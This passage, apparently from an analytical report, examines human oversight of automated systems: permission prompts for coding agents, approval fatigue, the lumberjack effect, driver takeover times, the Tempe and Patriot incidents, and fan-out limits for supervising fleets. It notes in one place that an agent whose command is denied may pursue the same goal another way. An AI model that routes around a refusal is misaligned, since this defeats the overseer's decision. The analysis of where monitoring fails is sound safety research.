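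| Errors she catches | Errors that pass | Total refusals | Justified refusals | Proposals she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | about 25 | 1 in 5 | 97.5% |
| 20% | 8 | about 22 | 1 in 11 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 9 | about 21 | 1 in 21 | 97.9% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of errors she approves nearly doubles, while her approval rate rises by less than half a percentage point. A manager who watched only the approval rate would not notice that she had almost stopped catching errors. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of these proposals. She also learns the wrong lesson from her refusals, since most of the proposals she refuses turn out to be harmless.

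The 1 per cent figure is invented, but it is close to what OpenAI sees. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval in manual mode. OpenAI had a second AI model review them instead, and it denied 7, or about 1 per cent. The model can be wrong, so its denials are only a rough guide to how many of the 720 were bad.

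Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic may well be right that many users click by reflex, but as the table shows, a reviewer who catches half of all errors could also approve 97 per cent. Measuring how well people review requires giving them proposals that are known to be bad.

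Anthropic did this too. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. If our reviewer did no better, eight or nine of her ten errors would pass. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that checks each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed 6 that testers had refused.

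The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably dulled their attention, which would fit what Salerno and colleagues heard from programmers who click through repeated requests. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would explain part of the fall.

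Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and people may take more care when they would have to repair any damage themselves. Anthropic's data from real use support the experiment's result, though they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, however, and may have kept manual approval for their riskier work.

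### Willingness to refuse

Yan's experiment is more encouraging about human reviewers. Thirty-four people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any money or personal data involved. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked these 60 per cent of the time, and allowed the actions the task required 94 per cent of the time.

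The reviewers had an easier job than a programmer does, because more than a third of the actions were overreach and they knew what each action would do. If they reviewed our 1,000 proposals at the same rates, they would catch 6 of the 10 errors but also refuse 58 good proposals, causing delays.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach because nobody had requested the call. A traveller who approves that call may want to know whether the plane is on time, in which case her approval is a real decision and the prompt has served its purpose. The 12 who let the assistant read private messages and the 7 who let it announce publicly that the user was travelling are more worrying.

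People do not seem generally reluctant to say no. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run individual commands, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a user may reject a plan because she wants a different feature, not because she has spotted a danger. Still, she can read a plan and form an opinion about it, which she often can't do with a shell command.

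A user's refusal may also achieve less than she intends. If she denies one command, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. That is useful if she objected to the method, but not if she objected to the goal. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are rejecting a single action or an entire approach.

She also cannot rely on her own sense of being in charge. Another of Yan's groups set standing rules before the day began, choosing whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. When the assistant asked about an overreach action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. Yan assigned some people to the rules group without randomisation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways,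 but both reported high control over the assistant.

### When approval is worth its cost

Someone who accepts all this can still defend approval for benefits that don't depend on the reviewer being good at catching errors. Approval slows the system down, creates a record, and leaves a person responsible.

The delay that approval prompts add limits how much damage a faulty system can do before anybody notices, but it is also the part that users like least. One of the programmers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this frustration creates new risks, because it drives people to switch off the restrictions altogether. Doing so removes the delay and any other benefit of the prompts.

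A log of approvals records who approved an action and when, but not what that person understood. On the Vincennes, the combat system automatically made the record that mattered. It contradicted the crew's memories and the ship's report to its superiors that the aircraft was descending. Designers can have a system keep such a record without requiring a person to approve its actions.

As for responsibility, the Vincennes investigators found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American sailor. Crist decided to send the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Many people involved in the decision could be named, but none was penalized. A penalty might have been unfair anyway if the person who approved the action had no realistic way to judge it. Responsibility is a better reason to require a reviewer's approval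 when she has the means to judge the action, because being responsible then gives her a motive to use them.

Whether approval is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm an error does. Suppose our reviewer spends 15 seconds on each of the 1,000 proposals, and each of her 20 mistaken refusals wastes five minutes, for a total of nearly six hours. If she stops five errors, each takes about 70 minutes to prevent. That is too long for a scratch file that anyone can restore in a moment, but very little for a customer database. If she catches only one error in ten, she prevents a single error in the same six hours.

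Experienced users seem to make a similar calculation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. A developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* has stopped approving actions in his own coding work, but reviews each one when the agent comments on other teams' code on his behalf. Mistakes there affect other people, and he presumably has far fewer proposals to read.

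Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on, although it found that testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if people review much better when requests are rare and the system is their own. The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this some support, since 77 per cent of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but again they were describing their own behaviour. A company that depends on such reviews could measure them as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous and counting how many people approve it.

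## Whether a supervisor notices a failure in time

A supervisor on the loop is not asked to approve actions before the system takes them, so she must notice for herself when one is wrong, perhaps after hours of correct ones.

In supervision by exception, a machine does the routine work while a person watches for rare failures. The argument for it is that machines do routine work faster and more consistently than people but sometimes fail in situations their designers did not foresee, which people handle better. If the machine gets one action in 1,000 wrong and the supervisor catches nine errors in ten, an error goes uncaught in only one action in 10,000.

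That multiplication works only if she still catches nine in ten when the machine does all the work. Her employer may have measured that rate while she was doing the job herself, or in a test where errors came every few minutes. The argument therefore assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that a passive observer stays as ready to act as an active operator. The psychologist Christopher Wickens disputes this in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (2021). He argues that automation helps while it works, but that people may respond badly when it fails, and that their response is worse the more the automation has been doing. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect.

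### How readiness fades

The most direct reason a supervisor notices a failure too late is lost situation awareness. While a driver is steering, she keeps track of how the road feels and what she just did because she needs both to choose her next movement. When the car steers itself, she can watch the same road without working anything out from it, and she gets less feedback because the wheel no longer pulls against her hands. If she then has to take over, she must rebuild her picture of the traffic before she can respond sensibly. As Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues point out in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (2020), that takes time she may not have.

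Supervisors can also miss a failure when they have plenty of time to notice it. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the autopilot had been steering by an estimated position for some 34 hours. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they read it from the faulty receiver and did not compare it with the second, independent one on the bridge.

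Complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than its real reliability warrants, makes such lapses more likely. Checking a very reliable machine less often than a bad one is sensible, but a supervisor can hardly learn from experience how reliable a very good machine is, and she will feel sure long before she has enough evidence. If she has watched 300 trips without a failure, she still can't rule out a failure rate of one trip in a hundred, because a machine that bad would produce 300 clean trips in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

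A supervisor may become less attentive as a machine becomes more reliable, so whether safety improves depends on whether failures fall by a larger factor than the share the supervisor misses rises. Suppose a machine fails ten times over some period and its supervisor catches eight of the failures, so two get through. If engineers halve the failures to five but the supervisor relaxes and catches only two, three get through, and the improvement has made things worse. If the engineers instead cut the failures to one, even a supervisor who caught only 30 per cent would let through 0.7 failures on average, which is better than the original two. Complacency alone therefore isn't an argument against more reliable machines, but it can make a modest improvement dangerous.

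The evidence that trust reduces monitoring is fairly good, though not uniform. In a simulator study by Payre and colleagues, reported by Papadimitriou and colleagues, drivers who trusted the automation more took longer to recover manual control in an emergency. Bailey and Scerbo found that pilots with high trust monitored less. On a simulated ship's bridge, however, the cadet who trusted the autopilot most recognised its failure fastest, and the cadets as a group showed no link between trust and recognition time.

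Figures for how often overreliance on automation causes trouble in practice are questionable. Papadimitriou and colleagues link 77 per cent of incidents in NASA's aviation safety database to overreliance, but they also cite an analysis of reports from the same database in which overreliance accounted for under 3 per cent of errors in situation awareness. The larger figure seems to come from research on incidents where somebody already suspected overreliance, so it cannot be a share of all incidents.

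Skill fades too, but more slowly. A pilot who hand-flies one landing a month will be less smooth than one who hand-flies every day, and the first pilot may not find out until the autopilot disconnects in a crosswind. Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall most easily what they use often.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge brought these points together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts nobody knew how to automate. They also ask the operator to check that the machine is doing the job correctly, although they installed it because it does the job better than the operator can. The operator must take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual, after a long period without practice. Watching for hours is also boring, which is itself a strain.

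### Experiments on automation that fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested whether the loss of readiness depends on how much the person still does. People made navigation decisions, some alone and others with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The system either recommended a choice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person vetoed it, or decided everything itself. The experimenters then made the system fail, and everyone had to decide unaided.

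People who had worked with automation took longer to decide after the failure, and slower decisions went with low situation awareness. Situation awareness suffered most under full automation and less where people had kept more control. People could still report what was in front of them but were worse at saying what it meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the shift from active to passive processing, because people who have to choose between options must work out how the facts bear on each one.

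A single laboratory task proves little about cockpits or power stations, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more within a stage of the work or takes over a later stage. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

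*tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs*

This version of tau is for rankings without ties. Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. Tau is +1 if performance improves in all three comparisons, and +0.33 if it improves in two and worsens in one. The table shows the averages across experiments.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
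|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is much clearer than the harm after a failure. Of the nine experiments on failures, five found that more automation made people worse at taking over, three found almost no relationship, and one found a modest improvement. Because the method uses ranks, it also cannot show whether people took a tenth of a second or a minute longer to recover.

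The most quoted result compares systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose actions. In experiments that made this comparison, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and about −0.9 after a failure. The study-by-study results show that the −0.9 comes from only two experiments, both from the same Berlin research group. It suggests that a display which diagnoses a fault is much safer to rely on than one which also selects the remedy, which is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found.

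*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) adds some support from a simulated flying task. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they controlled weapon release than when the automation did everything. Keeping that decision apparently made them more alert to the rest of the task.

### The dissent from the nuclear control room

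Most participants in those 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off would appear among professionals in a realistic setting. They had already argued, in their reply to Kaber, that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Eight licensed crews carried out operating procedures with a computerised system at four levels of automation, from doing none of the work to doing nearly all of it. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the automation could not continue with the procedure. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or reduce their workload. Their situation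 awareness rose with the level of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the system that helped the operators did not. An assistant that keeps working may well help people manage a fault elsewhere.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important certain readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
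- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and the experimenters gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion. To answer the point about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect of automation on response time or task performance.

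The objection about situation awareness seems right, and it greatly weakens the most surprising result. The objection about the valve is weaker. Automation often causes trouble when every component of the program works as designed but the world is not in the state the program requires. A supervisor has to handle that case too.

A bigger limitation is that these crews were hardly passive. They worked in teams on a demanding procedure, and after the first stuck valve they had reason to expect another. The experiment is some evidence that busy professionals can use a lot of automation without losing track of what the plant is doing. It provides little evidence about a person who sits alone for weeks watching a machine that has never failed. The student experiments don't cover that situation either, since most lasted hours at most. Designers can treat the lumberjack effect as a serious risk,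 but they have no good basis for predicting its size in a particular control room.

### How long drivers take to take over

Automated driving has produced far more measurements than any other field, because carmakers need to know how much warning a driver requires. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. An alert then sounds, and the researchers measure how long she takes to brake or steer.

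Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at another task. The average is therefore low partly because drivers in the laboratory were expecting a takeover.

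A driver who has her hands back on the wheel may not yet understand the traffic around her. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people 1- to 20-second video clips of a three-lane road, then asked them to place the other cars on a map and judge their speeds. Placement improved with longer clips until somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off.

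| What the driver can do | Time needed | Distance covered at 30 metres per second (67 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake or steer | 2.7 seconds on average | about 80 metres |
| Place the nearby cars fairly well | 7 to 12 seconds | 210 to 360 metres |
| Judge the speeds of those cars well | 20 seconds or more | 600 metres or more |
| Steer steadily | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,050 to 1,200 metres |

The rows come from different experiments with different tasks, so they are not stages that every driver passes through in order. They still show that the first row can be a misleading measure of readiness, because a driver who swerves after three seconds may not know about the car in the next lane.

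These times also make supervision by exception look faster than it is, because in most of the experiments an alert signaled the problem. When a car makes a mistake that it cannot detect, no alert sounds. In the earlier inequality, the time to notice must then be added to the time researchers have measured, which covers understanding, deciding and acting.

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers would intervene without an alert. On a test track, the drivers supervised a car that had driven itself faultlessly for half an hour behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in the road, and the automation did not brake for it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the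 object while looking at it. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the crashes mainly to high trust. The drivers who crashed saw the object but did not understand that the car would not respond to it.

This result points to a weakness in systems that judge a driver's readiness by her hands and eyes. They can detect that a driver has fallen asleep, but not whether an attentive-looking driver expects the car to stop by itself.

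The effect of automation on a driver's mental workload is unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because some studies had found a poor level of workload in partly automated cars while others had found about the same level as in manual driving.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles per hour. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing, and the car struck and killed her. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the automation and take over if it made a mistake.

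The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and with each change it lost track of where she was heading. It never identified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second at this point in case of a false alarm. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take control, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

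The operator saw almost none of this. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the crash. She took hold of the steering wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked just after.

At 44 miles per hour the car covered nearly 20 metres every second, so it was about 110 metres away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 28 metres, so somebody had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact. That left 4.2 seconds after detection in which to intervene. A person cannot see as far at night as radar can, so the operator probably had less time than that. The NTSB still judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the time the operator looked up, even an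 instant reaction could not have stopped the car, and the warning came only about four metres before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the Uber crash, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran after the crash, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

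Safety therefore depended on one person paying attention at the moment when software and sensors disagreed, and the company had removed most of the safeguards that might have kept that person attentive or made up for a lapse. An earlier warning would have helped, such as one that sounded when the software kept reclassifying an object in the road. A second operator might have told the first to put her phone away.

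### The Patriot missiles of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. Its crew can approve each engagement or let the system engage automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 to 23 March, they destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery without hurting anyone. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after mistaking the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

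According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight towards them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer, but received no reply. The inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably failed. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

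Unlike the operator in Tempe, the crew was watching and made a decision, but all the information they used came from the system they were supposed to check. Its classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no good view of the wider air traffic. According to the inquiry, their training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about identifying false alarms.

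Waiting might have saved the aircraft, since the inquiry concluded that the Tornado would probably have changed course and that the system would then have reclassified it. The crew could not know this, and if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed them. A better link to other units would have let them ask whether a friendly aircraft was in the area, and narrower classification rules might have kept the false symbol off their screen.

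A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in the war. The board described the system's operation as largely automatic and said the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach makes sense against a mass missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

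More involvement would help only if the operators also had independent information, and practice with cases in which the system is wrong.

### Experience and the moment of intervention

Both disasters involved trained supervisors, which raises the question of what more experienced supervisors do differently. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot in each tunnel until they intervened, which they could do once, by giving it a new point to head for. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

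Novices intervened earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups, who waited until closer to the point where the researchers had arranged for the robot to fail. Several people in those two groups explained that a robot that looks stuck often frees itself. The experienced group also gave better help, pointing the robot away from the obstacle, while less experienced people sometimes sent it into a passage too narrow for it. Robots covered more ground after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than they did alone, but help from novices brought no improvement.

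Response speed is therefore a poor measure of a supervisor's skill. Within the intervention window, the experienced operators spent longer deciding and got better results. They had time to do so because another twenty seconds against a tunnel wall doesn't harm the robot. Waiting that long in Tempe would have been useless, so experience has to include knowing how long it is safe to wait before intervening.

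Novices were also no less confident in their interventions than experienced participants. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, the experienced group at 6.8, and the intermediate group at only 4.2. A manager who chose robot supervisors by their confidence would therefore pick novices about as often as experienced people.

These results are tentative because the study had only five experts, and only 19 of the 27 participants gave confidence ratings. Each person also contributed four of the 108 runs, but the statistical tests appear to treat the runs as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

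Expertise matters more as automation spreads to people with no training. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that nearly a billion people use generative AI, which can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. It argues that researchers have established effects such as the lumberjack effect only in trained operators with bounded tasks, so nobody knows whether they hold for these users. That overstates the earlier participants' expertise, since many were students, but those students did practise one narrow task before anything failed. People who ask a chatbot about unrelated subjects, such as tax law and then a rash, get no such practice.

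Most participants in the robot study, especially novices, said they would rather the robot asked for help than have to work out for themselves when it needed some. Such requests would alert supervisors to any failure the robot could detect, but in one of the four tunnels it made a mistake it did not detect. At a junction, it chose a long tunnel that it had already explored over a short one that it had not. Because it was still moving freely, nothing prompted it to ask for help, and only a few of the 27 supervisors noticed the mistake and corrected it.

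## How many systems one person can supervise

The supervisors in the tunnel experiment had one robot each, but employers usually put a person on the loop so that she can supervise many. In 2005, according to Mitchell and colleagues, a Predator drone needed a crew of three, and the goal was to reverse the ratio and give one operator several aircraft. Under consent, every action that needs approval takes some of the operator's time, even if nothing is wrong with it. On the loop, she has to act only when something goes wrong, so if that is rare, she should be able to handle more aircraft.

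### The fan-out formula

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 10 minutes before it gets stuck, and a person needs 1 minute to free it. The 10 minutes are its neglect time, the time a system can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The 1 minute is its interaction time, the average time a person needs to get it working properly again, including finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the command. Waiting time is how long the robot stays stuck because the person hasn't dealt with it yet.

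Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise before they start to wait for attention. Mitchell and colleagues give the usual formula:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

For the warehouse robots, this gives 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. After the operator frees one robot, she has 10 minutes to free the ten others before the first needs her again, which leaves her no spare time. If she can spend only about 70 per cent of her time on interactions, the limit Mitchell and colleagues cite, she can manage seven robots.

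The formula also leaves out waiting, so they add it to the denominator:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

Some waiting happens during the interaction, while the operator works out a solution. Mitchell and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice. If each robot also waits 1 minute before the operator starts to help, fan-out falls to 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

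A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Failure to notice caused most of the waiting in one drone experiment. Gradual faults are especially easy to miss. For example, a robot with a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope drifts a little further off course each minute, but nothing obvious goes wrong at any particular moment.

The corrected formula describes a team better than it predicts how many systems a person can handle. Waiting time depends on how many robots the operator has, so nobody can measure it before choosing the number. The formula also treats every minute a robot waits as a minute of the operator's time. That is reasonable if she is watching the screen and hasn't noticed the problem. But if the robot is waiting in a queue, she is busy freeing another one, and the formula counts the same minute twice, as waiting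 and as interaction.

The harm from waiting also depends on how much spare time a system has. A drone that is ten minutes ahead of schedule can wait nine minutes for instructions and still reach its target on time, but a drone with no spare time misses the target if it waits at all.

### Why averages mislead

The formula requires the eleven robots to take turns needing help, which would happen only by luck. If they all get stuck at once, the operator reaches the last one after 10 minutes. More often, they get stuck at random times. The table gives the average wait in that case, using a standard queueing model in which neglect times vary randomly around 10 minutes and interaction times around 1 minute. The last column assumes that each robot takes exactly 1 minute to free.

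| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait, random breakdowns | Longest wait if all get stuck at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 96% | 4 minutes 34 seconds | 14 minutes |

With 11 robots, the operator is idle for about a sixth of her time, yet a stuck robot waits more than two minutes on average because she can't use the idle time from quiet periods in busy ones.

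In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme agree that average neglect and interaction times are too crude to predict how a team will behave. They use recorded missions to estimate how a vehicle's condition changes with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one she picks. They then combine these estimates in a simulation. They report that this model accurately described a simulated search-and-rescue mission and could predict the effects of changing the interface or the vehicles' autonomy.

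Their model still assumes that the vehicles are independent, so a problem with one does not make a problem with another more likely. That assumption is fair for robots that jam for unrelated reasons, but not for vehicles that share a road, a power supply or faulty software.

### What experiments have found

Porat and colleagues tested five drone operators, who began with five aircraft and a paper checklist. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft. With a display that marked faults, they could check ten aircraft as quickly as five.

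The researchers then grouped each aircraft's readings into four categories and kept adding aircraft. Operators felt they were losing control when the seventeenth was added. In the next version, each aircraft had a single icon on a map, and an alert sounded if it left its route. Operators noticed a stray aircraft in about five seconds instead of three minutes, and they could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft. Porat and colleagues set the limit for efficient supervision at 15.

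When the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed over time, operators could trace a fault to its source in under five minutes in 95 per cent of cases, much faster than before. But they spent more time tracing faults, so the number of aircraft each could supervise fell from 15 to ten. The higher figure therefore applies to operators who notice that something is wrong but mostly don't find out why.

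Supervising here meant checking engines, fuel and communications, which was much easier than controlling the mission. Porat and colleagues asked ten operators, each with three drones, to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. In a later test with better tools, operators could watch a building with three drones, but with four they felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds. The researchers concluded that one person could control at most three drones.

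Other published limits range from one vehicle to twelve. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* lists the largest number of vehicles that operators handled effectively in each of several simulations.

| What the operator supervised | Largest number |
|---|---|
| A drone that she navigated herself while also working its camera | 1 |
| Drones with an autopilot, or with sound alerts | 2 |
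| Drones that proposed actions for her approval | 4 |
| Combat drones that proposed targets and routes | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | 5 |
| Munitions that coordinated among themselves | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | 11 |
| Cruise missiles that she could redirect in flight | 12 |

These numbers differ partly because the operators had different jobs. The missiles were fast and never came back, so there was little time or fuel for anything except choosing a new target. Every aircraft under air traffic control had a pilot on board. The woman with one drone had to fly its route and search the ground at the same time.

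Cummings and her co-authors see a pattern in the level of automation. Operators handled four or five vehicles under management by consent, and eight to twelve once the designers introduced management by exception for navigation or for the mission. By their own classification, though, the operators redirecting missiles still worked by consent on mission decisions. The missiles and the coordinating munitions both had fully automatic navigation. Relieving the operator of a whole task may therefore matter more than letting the system act unless she objects.

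Researchers also measured success in different ways. In most of the studies, experts judged whether the operator's performance was acceptable. Cummings and her colleagues instead scored performance in one type of combat mission by fuel use, missed targets and delays. Performance fell sharply beyond about five drones, and the best number was between two and four. An operator may therefore cope with five drones but do better with three. Operators may also keep up with the work by relying less on their own judgment. In the experiment on combat drones that proposed targets, operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and the drones attacked more things that weren't targets.

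Sometimes the limit comes from the task rather than the operator. Porat and colleagues cite a study of drones over a city in which a fifth drone added almost nothing to the area covered, regardless of who was in charge of it. Workload also depends on how often the system requires decisions, and operators can become overloaded if it presents new plans too often. The maximum found in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another job, even with the same number of vehicles.

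### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have much higher ratios than any of these experiments. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, has gone from 20 cars per remote safety worker to 30, according to 虎嗅网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site that treats the change as central to making each car pay for itself.

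The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the workers may have different duties and Waymo's fleet presumably includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's figure may also be out of date. By September 2026 the company was running driverless taxis in 13 metropolitan areas, and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo doesn't disclose exact fleet sizes.

Waymo can have so many cars per agent because its agents don't watch the cars. A car requests advice when its software is uncertain, and the software may use or reject the advice. For most of a trip, then, no remote agent is on the loop. But when a car stops and can't proceed until an agent confirms that it may, that agent is in the loop. If the software is wrong but not uncertain, the car doesn't request advice. The robot that chose the wrong tunnel with high confidence had the same problem.

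Whether 43 cars are too many for one agent depends on how often they request help. If each request took a minute and each car made one about every 43 minutes, the agent would be busy without a break. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, received letters asking how often their remote staff intervene, and all refused to disclose it.

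Markey's office also worries about the signal delay between car and agent, which Waymo puts at about a quarter of a second for its agents abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that these agents work in the Philippines and make up about half of Waymo's total. The delay could matter when someone is steering a car remotely, as Tesla's staff can do at up to 10 miles per hour, but it matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for a free agent.

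### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests came in a "concentrated spike". This created a backlog that delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

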